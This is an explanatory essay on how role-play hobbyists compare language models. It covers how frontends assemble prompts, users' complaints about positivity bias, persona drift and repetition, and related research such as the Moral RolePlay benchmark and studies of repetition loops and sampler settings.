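# Role-play communities as informal evaluators of how language models hold a character

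## Who are the role-play users, and how do they compare models?

Role-play with a language model is interactive fiction in which a person writes the words and actions of one character and the model writes those of another. The scene develops turn by turn, much as it does in a tabletop role-playing game. The model predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Given a character's description and the conversation so far, it can keep writing that character's part for hours.

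The people who write this way, called role-play users here, read a lot of model output, and they read it closely because a reply that doesn't fit the character spoils the story. Many of them try several models and compare them in public, complaining, for example, that one makes every villain friendly or that another keeps repeating the same phrase. Academic and industrial researchers have run experiments on several of the same behaviours. How the users work affects whether their remarks agree with that research, whether they came before it, and how far anyone should rely on them.

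Much of the hobby runs on SillyTavern, a free frontend, which is a program that assembles text, sends it to a separate model on the user's own computer or a company's servers, and displays the reply. Volunteers started it in February 2023 as an offshoot of an earlier program, TavernAI. About three years later, its developers counted more than 300 contributors and described their audience as "savvy AI hobbyists".

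### One turn of a chat

A chat starts from a character card, a shareable file that holds a character's description, an opening message and sample dialogue. Most cards are shared as images, with the text stored in the file's metadata, according to *Sukino's Findings*, an index of guides, models and tools that a hobbyist maintains. An invented card for a mercenary might read as follows.

> Radka is a mercenary in her forties who hires out by the week. She is cold and suspicious. She wants payment before she listens, assumes that kindness hides a motive, and does not forgive a broken contract. In the opening message, Radka sits with her back to the tavern wall and does not get up. She says, "Money on the table first. Then you can tell me who sent you." In the sample dialogue, a traveller thanks Radka for saving his life, and she tells him what he owes.

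Suppose the user plays a young courier who needs an escort over the mountains and admits that he cannot pay. The courier's plea is a small part of what the model receives. SillyTavern's *Prompts* explains that the frontend combines the new message with other text and sends it all as one request. The request usually begins with the main prompt, also called the system prompt, which holds general instructions; the default version asks for the character's next reply in a fictional chat with the user. The request also includes Radka's card, whatever the user has written about the courier, any notes on the world of the story, the earlier messages of the chat and the plea itself. Users can add a closing instruction after all of this, and the developers say that models usually give it priority over the main prompt. For some types of connection, a template described in SillyTavern's *Context Template*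 sets how these pieces are arranged. Two people with the same card may therefore send a model rather different text.

*Sukino's Guides and Tips for AI Roleplay* tells readers to open the raw prompt behind a recent reply and look for their character in it. They will find that the model receives only one long block of text, in which the character card, settings and chat history are not treated as separate things.

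The length of that block is limited because a model can take in only so much text at once. This amount, called its context, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to SillyTavern's *Character Design*, a card's name, description, personality and scenario go into every request, but its other parts do not. The opening message is in effect the first message of the history, and the sample dialogue stays only until the history needs its space. As the chat outgrows the context, the oldest messages drop out. In a long story, the words "cold and suspicious" therefore stay in the context after the scene that first showed Radka being cold has disappeared. With early models, a card of 1,000 tokens took up about half of a 2,048-token context, and the rest held about three exchanges. Sukino now suggests a setting of 16,384 tokens for most home graphics cards.

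SillyTavern's developers warn that changing the main prompt has limited effect on a chat already under way, because the model continues in the style of the earlier messages. If Radka has been friendly for twenty messages, an instruction in the main prompt competes with twenty examples of her being friendly.

The model uses all this to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A rule called the sampler uses those probabilities to pick one token. The frontend or the program behind it adds that token to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Sampler settings control, among other things, how far the choice can stray from the most likely token. The choice is partly random, so the same request can produce a different reply each time.

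Users exploit this constantly. SillyTavern's *Chatting* describes the swipe, a control that produces an alternative reply from the same point in the chat. In one reply Radka turns the courier away, in the next she demands his horse as security, and in a third she pours him soup, confesses that she too was once young and poor, and takes the job for nothing. The user keeps whichever reply suits the story, edits it by hand, or deletes the second half and has the model continue from there. Users can also save a checkpoint or start a branch to continue one scene in two directions. With several of the programs that run models locally, a panel lists the tokens that the sampler passed over, with their probabilities, and the user can pick one and regenerate the reply from that word on. The panel appears not to work with Anthropic's or Google's hosted models.

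Experienced users discard many replies. Sukino advises editing a bad reply or swiping it away at once, because everything left in the history shapes what follows. Sukino also advises against arguing with the model, which only adds more of the unwanted material to the prompt. Swiping makes users' reports more useful, because somebody who swipes ten times from one point has drawn ten samples from one model on one fixed input, much as a laboratory tester would, though the tester would also record the results.

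### Assistants, open weights and fine-tunes

To play Radka, a model has to be cold even though its developer trained it to be pleasant. Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict text across an enormous collection of writing, after which it can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well. In the second stage, called post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of several answers people prefer. The model then follows instructions and, when nobody has given it another character, answers in the helpful, polite manner known as the default assistant persona.

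*The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on role-playing with language models, notes that people judge an assistant by its helpfulness and a played character by its fit with the part. It adds that if the part is the user's enemy, a more helpful model plays it worse. Among hobbyists, Sukino puts it more bluntly, calling models "corporate-made work assistants and problem solvers first" and saying that nobody trains them to stay in character or to challenge the user. That is probably too sweeping, since some developers do train for role-play. But newcomers to the hobby are likely to meet this explanation first, and it affects how they interpret a disappointing reply.

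Some role-play users try to change the model itself. They can do this with open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, GLM, Mistral and Llama, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini run only on servers that their developers control or license. A fine-tune is a version of a released model that someone, often a hobbyist, has trained further for a particular use, here usually fiction or role-play. Fine-tunes commonly start from a model that has already had post-training, so they may inherit some of its habits of style and behavior along with its abilities. Another common modification, which hobbyists call abliteration, alters the parameters so that the model refuses fewer requests.

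Another advantage of a downloaded model, for anyone comparing behaviour, is that the file stays the same. Hosted copies are less dependable, so two users who name the same model may not have used the same one. Sukino warns that free services mostly run heavily compressed versions, which perform worse than the originals, and that some cheap resellers pass off one model as another or lower the quality after a few weeks.

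### How many people do this?

Far more people talk to characters through a ready-made app than through their own frontend, according to the available counts. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) studies one such service, a website where users build characters for each other. According to press and web-traffic figures cited in the paper, Character.AI had over 20 million monthly users in October 2024, more than half of them were 24 or younger, and users spent an average of more than an hour a day on the platform. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025 over safety concerns, so the number and ages of its users have probably changed since.

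Lee and Joseph's own data are 2.1 million English-language greetings, the site's name for opening messages, from characters created by about a million users. Roughly one in four characters belonged to an identifiable fandom, though the cautious method would tend to undercount them. Most creators had written little about their characters. Only 33% of the characters had a long description, which the site limits to 500 characters of text, and only 4% had a definition, the field with room for a detailed personality. The sample is not random, because it started from creators featured on the site's front page and spread through the accounts they followed. Even so, a typical character there seems to consist of a name, a tagline and an opening message. When such a character turns bland, it is hard to tell whether the model lost the personality or was given little of one to begin with.

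SillyTavern runs on its users' own machines, and nobody has a reliable count of them. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 13,267 stars for the program in April 2025. A star is a bookmark on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. In *Feedback*, a post on Google's developer forum, an anonymous role-play user claims that the program has more than 20,000 stars and that its Discord chat group has tens of thousands of active members. The post is undated and gives no source for these numbers. Its writer also has a reason to make the community look large, because the post asks Google for looser filters. Neither stars nor memberships measure the number of users, but the community still looks small next to Character.AI's 20 million.

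The same writer describes the members as gamers and writers, many with a background in tabletop games, interactive fiction or literature. The writer says they treat the model as a "narrative engine" and that their stories can run from 50,000 to over 200,000 tokens. This is one enthusiast's account, but it fits the software, whose developers speak of "embracing the steep learning curve as part of the fun".

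Traffic data give a different view. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to hundreds of models; the co-authors work there and at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Role-play made up about 52% of all tokens sent to and from open-weight models. Programming came next with 15 to 20%. In May 2025 closed models still handled about 70% of role-play traffic, open models from outside China 22% and Chinese open models 8%. In the most recent weeks that the study covers, late in 2025, the closed share was down to 42% and that of the non-Chinese open models up to 43%, which leaves some 15% for the Chinese ones. (A figure caption in the same study has the open traffic split about evenly between Chinese and other models, which does not fit these percentages.)

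The 52% is a share of text, and role-play uses a lot of text because every turn sends the card and the history again. A single long chat can therefore outweigh many short questions. An automatic classifier assigned the categories from at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. It labelled about 0.25% of requests, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The study's "Roleplay" category also includes whatever the classifier labelled as adult content, and the study doesn't cover models that people run at home. The figure still supports the weaker claim that role-play is one of the main uses of open-weight models, at least through this service.

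Not everyone who uses SillyTavern uses open models. Sukino tells readers that cheap or free hosted models now outperform anything an ordinary gaming computer can run, and recommends running a model at home mainly to people who care about privacy or dislike usage limits. On the same page, Sukino writes that Claude is "widely regarded as the best roleplaying experience you can get". The *Feedback* writer prefers Gemini. In *pixi's practical modern botmaking*, a guide to writing cards, pixi asks readers to use a flagship closed model and adds, "Local models need not apply." For comparing models, then, whether a model is open or closed matters less than whether people choose their model or take the one an app supplies, because only those who choose can try Radka's card with different models.

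### From private impressions to shared records

SillyTavern makes that exchange easy by letting users save connection profiles, each with its own service, model and formatting, and switch between them mid-chat. The next swipe on Radka's last reply can then come from a different model, with the same card and history. An extension that Sukino lists as SwipeModelRoulette picks a saved connection at random for each swipe and does not announce the change. It is meant to add variety, but a user who judges the replies before checking which model wrote them has carried out a small blind comparison.

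Users share their conclusions from such trials online, most regularly in a weekly thread about the best models on r/SillyTavernAI, the program's Reddit forum. Sukino asks newcomers to read the last few weeks of this thread instead of starting their own, and to say what hardware or service they have and what they expect if they want a recommendation. Hardware matters because a model's number of parameters determines whether it fits in a graphics card's memory.

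Sukino's index also lists the open-weight models that users recommended most often as of January 2026. Most are fine-tunes or other modified versions, and a few are unmodified.

| Size (parameters) | Models on the list | Graphics memory to start with |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion | Silicon Maid, Kunoichi, Stheno v3.2, Lunaris v1 | 6–8 GB |
| 12–15 billion | Mag-Mell R1, Irix, Wayfarer 2, Snowpiercer v4 | 12–16 GB |
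| 24–32 billion | Magidonia v4.3, Dan's Personality Engine v1.3.0, Broken Tutu Transgression v2.0, an abliterated Gemma 3, QwQ, QwQ Snowdrop | 24 GB or more |
| 70–123 billion | Shakudo, Nevoria R1, Legion v2.1, Nova, Behemoth v1.2, Monstral | beyond one ordinary card |
| 358–685 billion | GLM 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 | in practice, a hosting service |

For readers who would rather use a free hosting service, the index recommends GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, a large Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3, among others. Lists like these go out of date within months. Several of the developers have since released newer models, so in late 2026 the family names are a better guide to what people discuss than the version numbers.

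The notes with these recommendations are short and comparative. Sukino thinks GLM writes well but is full of clichés and turns melodramatic, and that Kimi K2 Thinking is less clever than DeepSeek but has a fresher style. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can be drier, according to the index, but tend to keep closer to the character's description. This last point is a testable claim about a whole class of models, but the index doesn't separate it from the matters of taste around it. More technical notes are on Hugging Face, where most people download the models. A fine-tune's page there typically gives the prompt format the model needs, and a user who gets the format wrong may blame the model for the result.

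Guides are the longest-lived of these records. They are web pages by a single author, usually under a pseudonym, and the better ones carry dated change logs; Sukino revised the page of tips as recently as April 2026. Some include ways for readers to test the advice. In *Silly Tavern*, NG suggests blanking out the main prompt and the closing instructions, then running the same model again to see how differently it behaves. NG concluded that many apparent faults in the card came from overbearing instructions around it. Some advice in guides comes from forums. *The Character Foundry*, a worksheet for building SillyTavern characters, credits two named Reddit users for its main techniques, including a way of giving characters "friction". In this way, one person's post about a single prompt change can become a method that strangers follow, with credit to the source but no further evidence.

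Two other kinds of record are files that users load into the program. A preset tells the model how to write, whichever character it plays. Its author tailors it to personal preference and to the quirks of particular models, which is why Sukino's index sorts dozens of presets by the models they suit. The instructions in a preset for DeepSeek therefore show what its author found wrong with DeepSeek. A list of banned phrases contains wordings that its compiler was tired of seeing, in a format that lets certain local programs detect a phrase as it appears, delete it and generate something else. Whether or not the list improves the prose, it records what a model overuses, or at least what one reader noticed.

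Hobbyist leaderboards come closest to formal evaluation, but Sukino's summaries show that they measure quite different things. Baratan scores models' creative writing on compliance, comprehension, coherence, creativity and realism. Lunar has every model play the same six stereotyped characters and rates the results. Lunar's design is the closest to an experiment on character because the parts stay fixed while the model changes, though testing six broad types reveals little about how a model would play an unusual character with a detailed card. CrackedPepper sorts models by role-play style, strengths and weaknesses, with a separate entry for positivity bias, the users' term for a tendency towards kind characters and happy outcomes when the story calls for something else. The UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard is also popular with people choosing a role-play model, but it scores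 whether a model will answer factual questions on contentious subjects and whether its answers are correct, so a model could score well and still play Radka too kindly.

Four complaints about how models hold a character recur in this material. The first is positivity bias, where Radka warms to the courier, forgives him and finds a family, whatever her card says. The second is repetition, either as a verbatim loop, where the model copies a passage from earlier in the same chat, or as stock phrases that turn up across unrelated chats, which users call "slop". The third is what researchers call persona drift. Many users report that a character's personality fades as the chat grows long, until the mercenary of the opening scene has no distinctive traits left. The fourth is that characters give in to the user, so a courier who asks three times gets his escort for free.

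## Do models make characters too kind?

In early 2024, a role-play user called Sergal222 could not get villains to behave like villains in Yi-34B-200K-RPMerge, a free downloadable model for storytelling. In *Positivity Bias?*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, Sergal222 wrote that evil characters avoided doing harm and some ran away. A murder scene would turn into a sex scene that made no sense in the story. If the user's own character refused a few times, the villain would say goodbye, or apologise and switch to a "soothing tone". Sergal222 had already instructed the model to show the dark side of its characters without holding back, but reported that this had no effect.

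Sergal222's discussion has no exact date, but other records place it between early February and about the middle of March 2024. A hobbyist called brucethemoose made the model by merging (combining the parameters of several existing models without further training) and released it on 7 February 2024, according to its Hugging Face listing, *Yi 34B 200K RPMerge* (2024). Hugging Face numbers the discussions on each model's page in order, and Sergal222's is number 7. In number 9, *Yi 34b 200k context update*, another user asks about an upgrade to the underlying Yi model that had only just come out. Yi's developer, 01.AI, dates that upgrade to 7 March 2024 in the news list of *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*.

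Another user, Marinara, replied that villains on the same model had kidnapped and tortured Marinara's character without any prompting, and that Sergal222's character description was to blame. Marinara's own cards always give a villain a reason for cruelty, such as revenge for an earlier injury, and state outright that the character accepts doing terrible things. The two users had different cards and system prompts, so their disagreement doesn't settle whether the model or Sergal222's inputs caused the problem.

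Positivity bias differs from refusal in that the model keeps writing, often fluently, but makes the character kinder than she should be. Suppose the story calls for Radka to abandon the courier on the mountain because his money has run out. A model that refuses won't write the scene. A model with positivity bias writes it, but has her turn round halfway down the path and go back for him. Anyone can count refusals, but only a reader who knows Radka's character card will notice that the second model got her wrong. Because the two problems are separate, a model modified to refuse less may still make characters too kind.

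Hobbyists treat positivity bias and refusals as separate faults. In January 2025, a hobbyist called SicariusSicariiStuff released *Negative_LLAMA_70B*, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.3 meant to reduce positivity bias. Its model card, *Negative LLAMA 70B*, lists less positivity bias and low refusals as separate selling points. Training a model for role-play doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *General impression*, an undated discussion, a user praises the idea behind one role-play fine-tune but tells its maker that the model has a "strong and prevalent positivity bias".

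The complaint still appears in *Pura's Director Preset*, a set of SillyTavern instructions last updated in May 2026. In it, purachina calls the positivity bias of Claude Opus 4.6 "intense" and says the model is always trying to give everyone therapy. The preset has an optional "Friction Mode" that makes characters slower to agree and harder to impress. purachina adds that Claude Sonnet, a smaller model from the same company, mostly doesn't have the problem.

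People who find nothing wrong have less reason to post, though some do. In a different discussion also titled *Positivity Bias?*, KayJayEno wrote of expecting another Yi-34B merge to soften a group of sanitised, corporate characters and being pleased that it didn't. The posts show that some users saw the behaviour on several models over more than two years, but we can't tell from them how often it happens.

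### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

In November 2025 Yi, Jiang and colleagues at Tencent and Sun Yat-sen University published *Too Good to be Bad*, a test of whether models can play bad people. They started from a large collection of scenes from published fiction and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label each character with traits from a fixed list and one of four moral levels. Level 1 is for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. Level 2 is for people who mean well but have flaws or use questionable methods. Level 3 is for egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Level 4 is for villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*. Radka would probably count as an egoist.

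Villains made up only 2.6% of the labelled collection, so the researchers built a balanced test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level, drawn from 325 scenes. They told the model that it was an expert actor playing the named character, and that everything it wrote must keep to that character's persona and tone. They then gave it a profile and a description of the scene before the conversation started. This setup is close to what a frontend such as SillyTavern sends at the beginning of a chat.

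Other language models then rated the results. They looked for moments where speech, action or thought did not fit the character and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dm + 0.15T

where D is the sum of all the deductions, Dm is the largest single deduction and T is the number of turns the character speaks. Suppose Radka speaks twice. In her first turn she offers the courier a discount because he looks tired, which costs her 3 points, and in her second she wishes him luck, which costs her 2. Then D is 5, Dm is 3 and T is 2, so her score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.5.

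Across all the models, average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Almost three-quarters of the fall comes between flawed but good characters and egoists. The models had trouble playing selfish characters, but scored only 0.09 lower on villains than on egoists. Among the models with a reported figure for the step from flawed but good characters to egoists, the fall ranged from 0.24 for a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max. The pattern held whether the prompt said "you are" or "you are playing" the character.

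Which characters the drop affects may matter more to users than how large it is, since a story can do without a cruel villain like Joffrey more easily than it can do without anyone who drives a hard bargain. The drop is modest. A faultless performance would score above 5, so models already lose about 1.8 points on balance when they play an average hero, and they lose about 0.6 more when they play an average villain.

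The score includes a bonus of 0.15 points per turn, which Yi and colleagues added because a longer dialogue offers more chances to make a mistake. Four extra turns are worth 0.6 points, the whole gap between paragons and villains. If models gave villains fewer turns than heroes, the bonus could account for part of the decline in scores, but the researchers do not report turn counts by moral level.

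The raters are a larger worry because they are also language models, and Yi and colleagues do not describe comparing their ratings with those of human readers. LLM judges can be biased toward certain kinds of writing. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measured the tension of stories by whether a model could predict their endings, and found that stories by leading models had the least tension of any collection tested. Model judges using a scoring rubric still rated those stories above professional fiction. A judge with such a bias might overlook a softened villain, which would hide part of the decline, or mark down a convincing villain for being unpleasant, which would exaggerate it.

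Yi and colleagues also compared penalties by trait. Among the villains' negative traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew the highest average penalties, at 3.55, 3.54 and 3.52. Over all characters, negative traits averaged 3.41, neutral ones 3.23 and positive ones 3.16. The researchers conclude that models fail at portraying traits their training discourages, above all deceit and selfishness. Their figures for loyalty don't fit that account, since training doesn't discourage loyalty. Loyal characters drew higher penalties than manipulative ones at every level where both traits occur, with 3.74 against 3.39 among villains. Each character has several traits, so a penalty listed under one may be due to another.

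Skill at general conversation was a poor predictor of how well a model played villains. The researchers compared their villain scores with rankings from Arena, a website where people vote between the replies of anonymous chatbots. A reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 shared first place on Arena but came 14th of 18 as a villain. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, was tenth on Arena and first as a villain, with a score of 2.96. The next two places also went to open-weight models, from the DeepSeek and Kimi families. This fits the preferences of role-play users, who were often recommending GLM-4.6 a few months later. However, nearly all the models compared were near the top of Arena, and a link between the two abilities is hard to detect when the models are all good at conversation. The results give only faint support to purachina's distinction between Opus and Sonnet. They cover older versions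 of both, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.56 as a villain while Opus 4.1 scored 2.48.

Reasoning before answering did not help models play dark characters in a fresh scene, although hobbyists believe it keeps models closer to a character's description. In the seven models that could run with reasoning on or off, turning it on left the paragons' average unchanged and lowered the other three averages slightly, by 0.05 at most.

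### Too kind, or just out of character?

The score counts departures from the character in any direction, so a model can score low without being too nice. In one of the researchers' examples, two ancient schemers from a fantasy novel, Maeve and Erawan, meet outside his tower. She wants to get in, and he trusts nobody. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations, and each character lost 4 points for one lapse. The reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve called Erawan a fool and Erawan shoved and grabbed, and each character lost 8 points. Before the length bonus, GLM's two characters score 2.6 each, and Claude's score 0.5 and 0.6.

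Claude's schemers were not kind, and the raters marked them down partly for their anger, because manipulative people usually keep their tempers. But half of the lost points were for something closer to the users' complaint. Maeve gave away valuable information for almost nothing, and Erawan told her a family secret. Both were too forthcoming, as a helpful assistant might be. A mercenary with the same fault might be rude to the courier and still tell him the safest route for free.

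Sergal222 begins the same post with a similar complaint, that the model could not play a shy character. Shyness is harmless and no safety rule forbids it, but it is about as far from an assistant's eager manner as selfishness is. "Positivity bias" may therefore cover two problems, difficulty portraying immoral behaviour and difficulty portraying any character who is less open and obliging than a chatbot. The benchmark was designed to measure the first.

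### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful behaviour. They cite the traits that models failed to portray and the low rankings of the Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety training. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because it tested only finished models. Claude and GLM differ in size, data and much else besides their safety training. Villains may also be harder to write, since a manipulator has to say one thing while wanting another, which a hero usually doesn't have to do. Separating these explanations would require testing the same model before and after safety training.

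For *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 character profiles, about half of them of immoral people. They borrowed some of the categories from popular cards written by users of the frontend RisuAI. Five open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and a small Mistral, then played the characters. A character's morality made a large difference to the scores, while the layout of the profile and whether the character was famous or newly invented made little. In group scenes of 18 turns, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 44.8 points when at most one of the three characters was immoral and 35.6 when two or three were. The other four models averaged 5.9 to 8.4 points lower in the scenes with more immoral characters. GPT-4o did the scoring, and a human evaluation by the researchers showed the same trend.

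They then compared a single model before and after preference training, a stage of post-training in which it learned from judgements about which answers are better. Earlier in post-training, it had learned from examples of good answers.

| Score in group scenes | Moral, before preference training | Moral, after | Immoral, before | Immoral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character fidelity | 15.88 | 16.67 | 13.44 | 7.01 |
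| Human-likeness | 10.78 | 13.53 | 6.02 | 6.32 |
| Storyline quality | 32.45 | 46.08 | 26.66 | 39.95 |
| Average | 19.70 | 25.42 | 15.37 | 17.79 |

The average gap between moral and immoral casts grew from 4.33 to 7.63 points. (The paper prints the first gap as 4.53, which doesn't match its own averages.) The change is most telling in character fidelity, where preference training slightly improved the scores of the moral characters and nearly halved those of the immoral ones, while the stories around both became much better. A user who moved from the first version to the second would get a better-told story with a villain much less true to character, which fits Sergal222's complaint.

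This is better evidence for the researchers' explanation than anything in the Moral RolePlay study, but it has limits. Preference training teaches tone and helpfulness as well as safety, so models may play villains worse as a side effect of learning to be agreeable. There was also already a gap of 4.33 points before that stage, and the comparison doesn't include the original model trained only to predict text. In another test, the researchers rewrote moral profiles as immoral and immoral ones as moral. Making a good character bad lowered the largest Qwen model's score by 22 points, far more than the usual gap of 8, while making a bad character good raised it by only 3.5. If only morality had changed, the two figures should be closer, so the rewriting may have damaged some profiles.

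*SoundnessBench* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested whether models could judge the soundness of research proposals, and they approved far too many bad ones. A Qwen3.5 model caught 19.0% of the weak proposals before instruction training and 19.2% after it, which suggests that the habit didn't come from training the model to be agreeable. Approving a weak proposal isn't the same as softening a mercenary, but the result shows that a model can be too positive for reasons that go back to the text it first learned from. That text contains many stories in which a hard-hearted stranger turns out to be kind.

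More recent models still have this problem. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (August 2026) tested current models, including the open-weight GLM-5, for a bias towards benevolent choices. The bias was strongest when a model answered for itself, weaker when it played a described person, and weakest when it only had to predict what such a person would choose. The researchers also gave three models personas rewritten to be antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm, and none fully played the part. The order of the three conditions suggests that the models can predict what a nasty person would do more easily than they can play one.

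### Happy endings and flat stories

Radka warms to the courier, and by the last page they have opened an inn together. Users complain about plots this happy as well as about her manners, and researchers have studied such plots in stories that models write on their own. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (July 2024), Tian, Huang and colleagues compared machine-written stories with human ones and called the machine-written stories "homogeneously positive" and lacking in tension. The models they studied are now several generations old.

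Later work using other methods has found similar patterns. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped who likes and dislikes whom in science fiction stories. In the machine-written stories, friendly characters formed tight circles and hostile ties were sparse, whereas in the human-written stories the hostile ties were the denser ones. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that characters written by models tend to have transparent motives and neatly completed arcs, whatever the model's size. It also lists studies that disagree about quality, including one in which readers' ratings did not distinguish GPT-4's stories from well-regarded human ones on authenticity, empathy and emotional engagement.

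These results come from stories that a model writes alone, usually in one go. They apply only partly to role-play, where the user supplies half of the events and can discard a bad turn. The test most like a chat in this research has the model continue someone else's story.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, ran such a test and followed one model through its training. They cut off more than 3,000 short stories at various points, most of them from *The New Yorker*, and had four versions of the open model OLMo 32B write the rest: the raw text predictor and three successive stages of post-training. A classifier then labelled the emotion of each sentence. In the human endings of the *New Yorker* stories, about 41% of sentences expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity. Post-training reduced the share of such sentences, and neutral ones took their place. The stories also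 moved from topic to topic in more even steps. The raw predictor was already 8% below the human level of variation, and after the first stage of post-training the shortfall was 15%. (The researchers caution that this first comparison also involves a change in how they prompted the model.)

The increase was in neutral writing, so a post-trained model may make a scene less intense without making it warmer. Users can easily confuse the two, because a villain who stops threatening people seems kinder even if he has only become dull. A mercenary who silently counts the courier's coins and sets off has become flat, not really positive. An instruction to be cruel might help with a model that is too kind, but a flat model needs more variation of every kind, including tenderness.

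### Stories that keep their own tone

Some users also attribute the kindness to the story so far. In the RPMerge discussion, brucethemoose agreed with Marinara that the card was the likely cause, but added that the merge was prone to repetition. This could extend to mood, so if most of the story and its characters were positive, the model would not easily change mood. This follows from the fact that models continue the text they are given.

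justpassing, who writes long guides for users of the story-writing site Perchance, described the effect in both directions around New Year 2026. On the model that the site then used, a pleasant story would not turn violent unless the user wrote the violence in. In a violent world a nice character could not last, and an evil character resisted every attempt at conversion because kindness no longer fitted the context. justpassing was apparently answering somebody who could not get a cheerful story at all. To change a character's outlook, the guide recommends changing the world around the character by hand, one small step at a time.

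The experiments suggest that models do lean towards kindness, and don't just keep up the polite mood in which chats tend to begin. In the Moral RolePlay test, there was no earlier conversation to copy and the profile and scene were as dark as the character, yet models still played egoists and villains less well than kinder characters. Even justpassing noticed a tilt, and warned that the model might drift back to "sunshine and rainbows" after a user had deliberately introduced violence.

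The two explanations can work together. A model with a slight lean towards kindness lets Radka smile once. The next reply builds on that smile, and twenty messages later she is pouring soup. A small lean in each reply can therefore produce a large change over a long chat, which may be why users describe the bias in stronger terms than a gap of 0.6 points would suggest. Long chats also bring other pressures, including a return to the default assistant's manner and the user's own insistence.

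Reports of models that are too hostile are less common in this material, and some of the hostility comes from users' own corrections. purachina warns that the latest version of the preset "may increase negativity bias a bit" and tells people who want warmer characters to ask for them. In *SoundnessBench*, telling the instruction-trained Qwen model to judge harshly produced the same overshoot. The share of weak proposals it caught rose from 19% to 89%, but the share of good ones it recognised fell from 93% to 17%.

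Users already have the tools to test how much of the kindness comes from the history. They would write two openings of equal length for the same card, one in which Radka has just done the courier a favour and one in which she has just robbed him. Then they would swipe twenty times from each and count the replies that move away from the opening's mood. If only the story's tone mattered, the two counts would be about the same. If the model also leans towards kindness, Radka should apologise after the robbery more often than she turns on the courier after the favour.

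## Do models repeat themselves and reuse the same phrases?

When role-play users complain of repetition, they can mean either of two faults. In a verbatim loop, one reply ends with Radka pushing the courier's purse back across the table, and the next four replies end with the same sentence. Stock phrases become noticeable only across chats. A shiver runs down the courier's spine, just as one ran down an astronaut's spine in last week's story, and the innkeeper and the astronaut are both named Elara. Each story may read well enough alone, but a user who has read fifty of them is tired of the repeated phrases and names.

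Starting a new chat removes a loop, because the repeated passage is no longer in the context. It doesn't affect stock phrases, which come from the model itself. A researcher can find a loop by searching one transcript for repeated passages, but to identify a stock phrase they need many separate outputs and a body of human writing for comparison, since people use clichés too.

### How a loop keeps itself going

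Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), trained a model of 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and had it always choose the most likely next token. It would write a reasonable sentence about the location of a lunar crater and then repeat it over and over. In the human-written Wikipedia articles, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

To find out why the model repeated itself, Xu and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They fed the model 100 copies of each in a row and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. In one of their examples, many words could follow "I love" at first. But if the context already contains "I love oranges. I love", the model gives "oranges" a higher probability, apparently because it has learned to copy whatever followed the same words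 earlier. After one previous copy, the probability had risen for more than 90% of tokens. It kept rising with further copies until it levelled off, an effect the researchers call self-reinforcement.

In Radka's case, the sentence about the purse is at first one of many that the model could have written. Once it is in the history, it serves as an example the next time a reply begins "She pushes", so the model is more likely to finish the sentence the same way. If it does, the history contains two examples, and a third copy is more likely still. Sukino's advice to edit or swipe away a bad reply at once makes sense because a loop is easiest to stop before the second copy.

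Even random strings of words reinforced themselves, so a model can copy a passage that makes no sense. Ordinary sentences did so faster, and the effect was strongest for sentences that had a high probability to begin with. Stock phrases also have a high probability, so they may start loops easily, although Xu and colleagues did not test this. They studied copies that directly followed each other, whereas in role-play the user's messages come in between. The copying should work across such a gap, but they did not measure how strongly.

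Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated the measurement on eleven newer open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Again, the probability of continuing the loop climbed steeply over the first few copies. They also found that top-p, a common sampler setting, can make a loop impossible to leave. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.9, and discards the rest. If one token's probability reaches the threshold by itself, it is the only token left to choose.

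Suppose the sentence about the purse has ten tokens, and each has a probability of 0.9 once the sentence has started to repeat. If the sampler draws from all tokens, the chance of another complete copy is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

and the chance of three more in a row is about 4%. With top-p set to 0.9, the sampler has no alternative at any of the ten steps. The chance of another copy is 100%, and it stays there for as long as the probabilities don't fall. In the tests, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, had become inescapable in this way by the last ten copies. None had when the sampler drew from all tokens.

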